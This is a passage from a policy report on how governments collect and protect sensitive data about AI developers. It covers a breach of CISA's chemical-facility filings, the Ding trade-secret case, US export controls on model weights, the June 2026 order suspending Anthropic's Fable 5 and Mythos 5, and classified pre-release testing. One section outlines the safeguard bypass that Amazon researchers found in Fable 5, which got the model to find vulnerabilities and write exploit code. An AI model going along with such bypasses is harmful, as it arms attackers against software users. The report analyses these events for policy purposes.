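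### The chemical companies' own accounts of their weak points

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme required companies that held large enough amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to tell the government what they stored. Companies with high-risk sites also had to explain how they protected those sites. They filed through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the cybersecurity agency CISA. The table compares the contents of the filings, as CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* describes them, with the nearest equivalents for an AI developer.

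| Filing | What it could contain | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen survey | The site's address; the quantity, concentration and storage of its chemicals | The location and size of a computing cluster; results of tests for dangerous abilities |
| Security Vulnerability Assessment | Critical assets; the type and location of security features; how chemicals arrive and leave | An assessment of how someone could steal the model weights |
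| Site Security Plan | How the company dealt with its weaknesses; existing and planned barriers, alarms and cybersecurity controls | A plan for protecting the weights, including protections not yet in place |
| Personnel Surety Program submission | Names, birth dates and sometimes passport numbers of people seeking access to restricted areas | A list of the staff who can reach the weights |

The aggregation argument applies to these filings because someone who had them all could compare the sites and pick the one with the weakest defences.

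The comparison is limited because an attacker who knows where a chemical plant's fences and alarms are still has to go there, whereas a foreign state might steal model weights over a network. A description of an AI company's digital defences could therefore be more directly useful to a distant thief. It would also go out of date sooner, because software is easier to change than physical barriers.

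The intruder got in on January 23, 2024, through CISA's Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a device that lets users reach a network remotely, and installed a web shell on it, a program that accepts commands over the web. The web shell could run malicious commands and write files to the underlying system, and the intruder used it several times over two days. CISA noticed suspicious activity on January 26, took the system offline, isolated it from the rest of the network and started an investigation.

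The investigators found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the Ivanti device, copied data out of the system or stolen login details. CISA had encrypted all the information with AES-256, a strong standard method, and the intruder's type of access did not reach the keys. Even so, CISA warned that the intruder might have accessed all four kinds of filing, as well as user accounts. It advised users who had reused their password for the system on other accounts to change it there. Because so many people and organisations were potentially at risk, the intrusion counted as a "major incident" under the federal information security law.

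No theft of chemical security plans has been proven in this case. The encryption and quick discovery make a large loss of readable files unlikely. Investigators found no evidence of theft, but that does not rule it out, and CISA's notice omits which logs they had and how complete those logs were. CISA identified the attacker only as a "malicious actor".

The press first reported the intrusion in March 2024, and CISA then confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA (2024) wrote to the companies on June 20, nearly five months after it discovered the intrusion. An AI developer in that position would want a warning within hours, so that it could replace passwords or move its model weights before a thief used the file.

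CISA could not warn the workers directly because the programme had not authorised it to collect their addresses or other contact details, so it asked the companies to pass on the news. Not holding those details kept them from the intruder but made it harder to help the people affected. A custodian of AI developers' files could avoid this problem by keeping one emergency contact for each company, stored separately from the files.

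Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, but CISA still held the filings six months later. With a fixed date for deleting them, CISA would have left less for an intruder to find. BIS probably still holds the answers to its 2024 survey too.

### Theft from a company: the Ding case

Google also lost secrets, and it took longer to discover the loss than any of the three agencies did. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024, worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. His job gave him access to confidential files about those data centres.

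The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists Google's safeguards. Guards and badge readers controlled access to its buildings, staff needed two-factor authentication to log in, and only employees who worked on a subject could open its most sensitive files. Google also logged file transfers and limited network access for employees travelling in China. Prosecutors had reason to present these measures favourably, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. But the list is long enough to show that Google had not simply neglected security.

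According to the indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. The uploads began on May 21, 2022, and continued for almost a year. Google detected a later upload in December 2023, but Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his earlier network activity only after learning, around December 29, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one.

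The stolen material described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. It came to more than two thousand pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The listed secrets were know-how and did not include model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

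On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand. On September 1 the judge called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

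Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts restored. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three linked firms, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. MiraclePlus denies investing in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

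### Comparing the two custodians

Google lost files to an employee who had permission to read them. Outsiders breached the three agencies, each time through a contractor's login or a supplier's product. An agency that holds developer information, and the developers themselves, would need to guard against both insiders and outsiders. Encryption like CISA's helps against an outsider who never reaches the keys, but it does little against an employee who opens the files as part of the job.

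Four cases are too few to show whether governments or companies protect information better. They are also a skewed sample, because federal agencies have to report major incidents to Congress, while a company can often keep quiet about a theft that doesn't involve personal data. The public record therefore probably makes governments look worse relative to companies than they are.

Moving a file from a company to an agency may also change how the United States responds if someone steals it. In 2015, American officials distinguished between stealing secrets to help a country's businesses, which they treated as a crime, and spying for national security, which they answered with counterintelligence. The Congressional Research Service therefore thought criminal charges over the OPM breach were unlikely. Clapper said the United States would not have hesitated to take such files itself, given the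 chance. A company's security plan might thus become a more accepted target for spies once it is in a government archive.

Despite this distinction, the United States sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker, in January 2025 over a recent intrusion into the Treasury Department's network. The US announcement, as reported in Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*, linked Yin to China's Ministry of State Security. The Treasury case shows that intrusions into civilian agencies continued after the breach of the chemical files.

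### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented figures illustrates the effect of a central archive. Five developers each have a 4% chance of a breach in any year, and a breach exposes the developer's whole file on security and testing. A government archive with copies of all five files also has a 4% chance of a breach each year. The breaches are independent of one another.

| Chance in one year | Companies alone | Companies and archive |
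|---|---|---|
| A particular developer's file leaks | 4% | 7.84% |
| At least one file leaks | 18.5% | 21.7% |
| All five files leak | About 1 in 10 million | About 4% |

A thief who wants the full set needs only one breach if the archive exists, but five separate breaches if it doesn't, which has a probability of 0.04⁵. A file held in both places stays secret only if both custodians avoid a breach. The probability of that is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so the chance of a leak is 7.84%.

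The archive adds only about three percentage points to the chance that something leaks, because a thief can already target five companies. It nearly doubles the risk to any one developer's file. It also makes the loss of the complete set, which the aggregation argument is about, about 400,000 times as likely.

The one-year figures overstate this contrast because a thief could steal the five files in different years. Over ten years, the chance that all five companies are breached at least once is about 0.4%, compared with about 34% for the archive. Some of the companies' files would be years old by the time the thief had all five, whereas one breach of the archive would yield a current set.

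The custodians are also unlikely to be equally secure. If better protection cut the archive's risk to 1%, a particular file would have a 4.96% chance of leaking, not much more than if the company alone held it. The complete set would still be about 100,000 times as likely to leak as it would be without the archive. Keeping the five files in separate systems with separate keys would reduce that risk more directly, but make it harder for officials to compare the companies.

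The model's least realistic assumption is that breaches at different companies are independent, since companies often use the same suppliers. If a quarter of each developer's 4% annual risk comes from one shared supplier, there is a 1% chance each year of a flaw that exposes all five developers at once. The chance of losing every company's file is then about 1% even without an archive, and the archive's 4% risk is only four times as high. Such a flaw is possible, since the key that Storm-0558 obtained could have opened mailboxes at several companies and their regulator in the same week.

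The model also treats every breach as equally harmful. An intruder inside a developer's network might reach the weights and training methods, which a well-designed archive would not hold. But an archive could contain the government's comparison of the companies, which none of the five companies' files would include.

Finally, the model leaves out the reason for collecting the files. Suppose officials compare the security plans, find a weakness that several developers share, and get it fixed, which cuts each developer's yearly risk from 4% to 3%. A given file would still be more likely to leak than if the government had never collected it (6.9% instead of 4%). But the archive holds no weights, so only breaches at the developers put those at risk. If every such breach exposed the weights, the chance that at least one of the five developers would lose them in a year would fall from 18.5% to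 14.1%.

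## Export controls on the models themselves, 2025 and 2026

A government can learn about a developer by sending it questions, as BIS did in 2024, or by forbidding it to give foreigners its models and then hearing its case for an exception. The US Commerce Department has restricted AI models in this second way twice. A January 2025 rule covered model weights, but the department abandoned it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it sent an order to a single company, Anthropic, and withdrew it 18 days later. Officials did not present either measure as a way of collecting information, but the second produced a good deal of it.

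### The 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of its provisions dealt with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of the strongest "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, the figure BIS had proposed for its quarterly reports, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). BIS worried that anyone who had copied the weights could send them anywhere in the world instantly.

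A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies. The 18 excluded Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could keep weights abroad without a licence if the data centre met specified security standards, except in China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. They could also share weights with their permanent foreign staff, which would otherwise have counted as a deemed export.

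BIS left out openly released weights because the export regulations do not apply to published software and technology (ArentFox Schiff, *The Parting Blow*). A licence requirement would have achieved little anyway, because nobody can practically contain weights after their release (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

The strength of open models also determined which closed models needed a licence. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used less computing power than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by an average of common benchmarks. For example, if matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it was above the original threshold. The open model could come from any country, so a strong release by a Chinese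 company would have allowed some American models to be exported without a licence. The exemption was sensible because there is little point in withholding a model from a foreign state that can download an equally good one.

Applicants to export weights would have used BIS's ordinary form, which identifies the item, the recipient and the intended use, and the rule required no special contents. BIS would have learned more from two other procedures. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model fell below the threshold, and would presumably have had to report how much computing power it had used and how the model scored. To store weights abroad without a licence, a company needed an accredited assessor to certify the data centre's security every year, and BIS could see the certificate. Among other things, the operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used,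 limit how fast data could leave through each interface, and vet staff who had unescorted access. A similar certificate could have replaced many of the detailed security answers that BIS wanted under its reporting rule.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Reddie describes 4E091 as an entry that BIS does not currently enforce. Either way, BIS received none of the information.

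### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. The company considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

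Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) summarises the account White House officials gave the Washington Post. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations with early access, and officials had approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 more had access but did not name them for several days, and officials began to consider export controls. They also found that the list included a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* names the company as SK Telecom and adds that Anthropic cut off its access as soon as the White House asked. SK Telecom denied any ties to China (James, *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*).

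The immediate cause of the order was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Reddie. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the demand for "an individually-validated license". Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

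The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans.

Lutnick's letter named the risk officials feared, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but it did not describe the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

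Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave a Chinese intelligence service nothing it could not already get from a Chinese model.

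Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the flaw. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. A person close to the company also told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved the launch. The government's worry is still understandable, because Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and if someone could find a minor bypass within three days, someone might also find a serious one.

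### Whether remote access is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No previously known letter had covered all foreigners.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain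 countries, including China and Russia. This second provision matches the fear in Lutnick's letter, but the order was broader and applied equally to Canadians, Britons and Russians.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. The weights stayed on its suppliers' servers, and users saw only the model's answers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The security guidelines in the 2025 rule also left foreign data centres free to offer remote access to models. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

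The Harvard Law Review essay considers the department's possible reply that access to a model amounts to a release of the technology, because foreign companies can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Distillation means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this argument weak because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. A company may give a foreign national in the United States a program in object code, the form that a computer runs, without making a deemed export, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since that access probably does count as a release.

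Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The department withdrew the order a week later.

### What Anthropic had to show

The department published no criteria that Anthropic had to meet. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what criteria would lead him to lift the order, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the flaw first. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with the government's security concerns, according to people cited by Fortune (2026). The company's technical staff met officials almost every day.

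Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. In the first, on June 26, he wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to the organisations listed in Annex A, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline.

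On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models, and tell it about malicious activity. The department could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier is a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, it stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily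 strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the flaw alone does not explain why the department took two models off the market.

The company also promised that before broadly releasing any future model that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It would also report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, share its threat reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research.

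The new classifier applied to every user, American or foreign. Export control was a poor match for the problem because a jailbreak works equally well for domestic criminals and foreign spies. In practice, the order gave the department leverage to obtain a safety measure that it had no clear power to demand directly.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without receiving an export order. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's first concession to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after showing officials what the model could do. The company said the partners' "participation has been shared with the government" and called the limited release a short-term step towards broader availability in the coming weeks. Axios reports that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

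An executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary testing before release and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. But OpenAI's main competitor had lost its two best models on 90 minutes' notice, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat a request as optional.

### How a ban produces information

A company under an export ban loses business until it satisfies officials, so it has a strong incentive to tell them whatever might persuade them. The threat of a ban can have a similar effect. The table shows what companies disclosed, or would have disclosed, in each case.

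| Case | Disclosure to the government | What the company got |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a ruling on 4E091, 2025 (never in use) | Probably training computation and benchmark scores | Confirmation that it needed no licence |
| Early access to Mythos, spring 2026 | Names of 111 user organisations | Approval of the list |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | New safeguards for testing; a promise of early access to future models | Withdrawal of the controls |
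| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A preview of the model's abilities; names of the first users | A limited release without an order |

BIS's 2024 proposal listed its topics, set deadlines for companies and relied on a statute that kept the answers confidential. Licence talks have no fixed list of questions, so officials can go straight to what worries them, and a frightened company may volunteer facts they would not have thought to request. But the public cannot tell what information the government now holds. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed.

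The Export Control Reform Act exempts licence applications from Freedom of Information Act requests unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release would be in the national interest. It is less clear how far the exemption covers material that a company hands over in negotiations without filing an application, so legal protection for that material may also be less complete.

Some of this material would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Annex A shows which institutions have one of the strongest tools for finding flaws in their own systems, and its omissions suggest which ones may not. Amazon's report described a way around Fable 5's safeguards that worked at least until the new classifier was in place. Regular early access would give the government access to the safeguards of several unreleased models. If test results showed which attacks still worked, someone who stole those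 results could use them to get past the safeguards.

The order also encouraged companies to gather more information about their users. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls of this kind. With nationality data, Anthropic might have kept its American customers online in June. But it already keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. If it linked those records to nationality, a foreign intelligence service that obtained them would see what its country's citizens were asking an American model.

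### Who rents the computing power

Controls on chips can produce information about customers in the same way. The diffusion rule would have openly required this of data-centre operators from outside the favoured countries that sought standing approval to receive advanced chips. They would have had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, then report their current customers every six months. BIS also told cloud companies that if they helped a customer from outside those countries train a model above the 4E091 threshold, they should ask whether the customer meant to export it.

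BIS wanted to close a loophole in its chip export controls. After the United States restricted chip exports in 2022 and 2023, companies from China and other restricted countries increasingly rented computing power from data centres and cloud services abroad, according to Gibson Dunn. If a chip licence depended on who would use the computing power, exporters and data-centre operators would have to identify the customers, and BIS would get that information from their licence applications. Over time, BIS could learn which Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and where. A foreign reader of the same applications would learn which of those arrangements BIS had noticed.

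### Arguments over restricting foreign access

The main argument for controlling access as well as weights is that a foreign state can use a model without possessing it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which accompanied the diffusion rule, warned that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American, for purposes such as mass surveillance. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a case that Anthropic reported. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Controls on weights could not have prevented this and would not stop distillation. Access is also easier to take back than a stolen file, as Anthropic showed when it shut off both models the same day. A letter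 can take effect that quickly, whereas the diffusion rule gave companies four months' notice.

Issuing controls quickly makes them less predictable. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the Export Control Reform Act calls for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules. The June letters met at most the last of these criteria. Other developers could not learn from them what would trigger an order, and Anthropic had no right to a hearing or an appeal. RUSI's article adds that without a common standard each company has to bargain alone, and that a company already in dispute with the government has little leverage. Anthropic was in that position because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

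Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Two proposals would make the criteria clearer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in an existing category for newly controlled items. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same work. An emergency might justify sending the first letter without published criteria, but the department still stated none in the following 18 days.

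Critics also say that such orders drive allies away. The June 12 order treated the 18 allies favoured by the 2025 rule no better than China, and European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. RUSI's article describes a British industry group that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, a European Union package on technological sovereignty, and a national programme in Singapore that builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also cites Latam-GPT, a Latin American model announced in February 2026, four months before the order. Interest in alternatives was therefore already growing, and an 18-day interruption is too short to show that customers moved because of it. Such orders do give customers a reason to seek alternatives, however. Spencer Fane advises companies that buy AI services to make sure they can switch models,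 and the US government cannot shut off a Chinese model that a customer has already downloaded.

Export controls cannot recall published weights, whichever country they come from. The government's voluntary testing framework also exempted open-weight models, but *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the industry in August 2026 that they were considering a change. Entry 4E091 took account of this limit on export controls by covering only models more advanced than the best open-weight one. The order to Anthropic had no such test, so the department could ban Fable 5 over a task that, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese competitor's model could also perform.

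## Classified testing under the June 2026 executive order

Anthropic's June 2026 promise to let government testers examine its future models early added to an existing arrangement. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had run voluntary partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. On May 5, 2026, it also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own deals to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

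CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. When a model refuses a tester's requests, the tester learns little about what it could do for someone who bypasses the refusals. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

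Under BIS's proposal, developers would have reported the results of their own tests to the government. CAISI produces its own findings, so it can compare unreleased models from five rival developers, which none of the five can do. Its access is also sensitive, because an intruder who took over a tester's account could query a model that has no safeguards without having to steal the weights. Yet CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

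### What section 3 of the order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Section 3 of the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a testing process led by security agencies:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
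2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

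A company that planned to give a covered model to its partners on October 1 could open it to the government on September 1. An earlier draft allowed 90 days instead of 30. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the change a "game changer", because companies could fit a 30-day review into their other preparations without delaying a release. Sacks also wrote that the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to every new version number, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

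The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could fall below the NSA's threshold. CAISI has also tested models for help with biological and chemical weapons.

Access comes with "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", but the order leaves their content to a later framework. The reference to insider risk is welcome, since the Ding case showed how much an employee with authorized access can take. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer whose file leaked would have to rely on a contract or on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act. The confidentiality clause that protected BIS's survey answers would not apply.

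The order states that it does not make licensing or preclearance mandatory. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have required either without a statute authorizing it, and the order invokes none.

Classification suits the benchmark and the assessments better than it suited the answers to BIS's survey. The government produces both, so they clearly meet the condition that it own or control what it classifies. However, developers get the results only "as appropriate", and their staff may need clearances to read them.

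The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that hostile actors could target federal systems that concentrate model details and cyber-threat data. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results. Their answers would include know-how. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. At any time, the clearinghouse could hold a list of confirmed flaws that have not yet been fixed.

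### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official said they had finished on time, and the next day officials went through the document with invited companies. The White House did not publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process and not the framework. The official, quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), said that documents being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unclear, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

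Most public information about data handling comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the government would hold models in high-security environments during the 30-day review, limit employees' access to them, and keep detailed logs of who used them. These are sensible terms. The Commerce Department lacked such logs when hackers read its email in 2023.

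Axios's use of the word "stored" matters because the security risk depends on what the government keeps. If the government receives a copy of the weights, its systems hold what a foreign state would most like to steal. If testers instead connect to a model on the developer's own servers, the government needs to keep only the test results. The published accounts do not make clear which arrangement applies, and it may differ between companies. They also mention no date for deleting test results and no deadline for warning a developer after a breach. In the chemical case, CISA took nearly five months to warn those affected.

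Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This probably reduces the risk from a leak, because the findings stay secret for less time before the model is public, but it also leaves less time to fix problems the testers find. Several offices would take part in the review instead of a single agency, which adds expertise but also means more people see the material.

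The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without making clear what either phrase means. *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the government was in effect telling companies they would know such a model when they were making one. Officials did not let participants at the August briefing scan or photograph the text, so even they largely had to rely on memory. This is a poor basis for security rules, because a company that cannot reread the government's promises will find it hard to notice when someone breaks them.

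### The halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop issuing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal attributed the halt to growing concern about national security in an article carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a larger part in testing.

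Some officials saw a struggle for control. They thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross wanted more say over it. Both explanations may be true. OpenAI defended CAISI, which continued to test models internally.

White House officials had already told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. This seems to have protected little, since the press had reported the agreements and named all five developers.

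The halt was partial. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. But CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's AI plan it was supposed to study these and publish where appropriate.

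Members of both parties objected or asked for explanations:

- In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role and that adversaries might steal the technology. In a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because its reports helped American researchers and warned businesses about flaws in Chinese models.
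- On August 3, five Democratic senators asked six officials which agencies evaluated models, whether outside experts could help with the benchmark, and how a company could rebut a finding while keeping its business information confidential. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.
- On August 13, Khanna asked for the specific reasons for blocking CAISI's reports and removing the announcement.

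In a letter quoted in his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Bessent which facts about undisclosed models mattered most to national security and how hard it would be for China to steal the models' weights.

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent director. The White House had forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July. The centre had not resumed its safety reports. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hoped the connection would bring the centre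 more influence and money.

The informality is also a security problem. Formal reporting normally comes with rules about who may see a document and records of who did. If staff share results in conversations and private briefings, a developer may not know who has learned about its model's weak points, and an investigator would have trouble tracing a leak.

### A task force under the intelligence director

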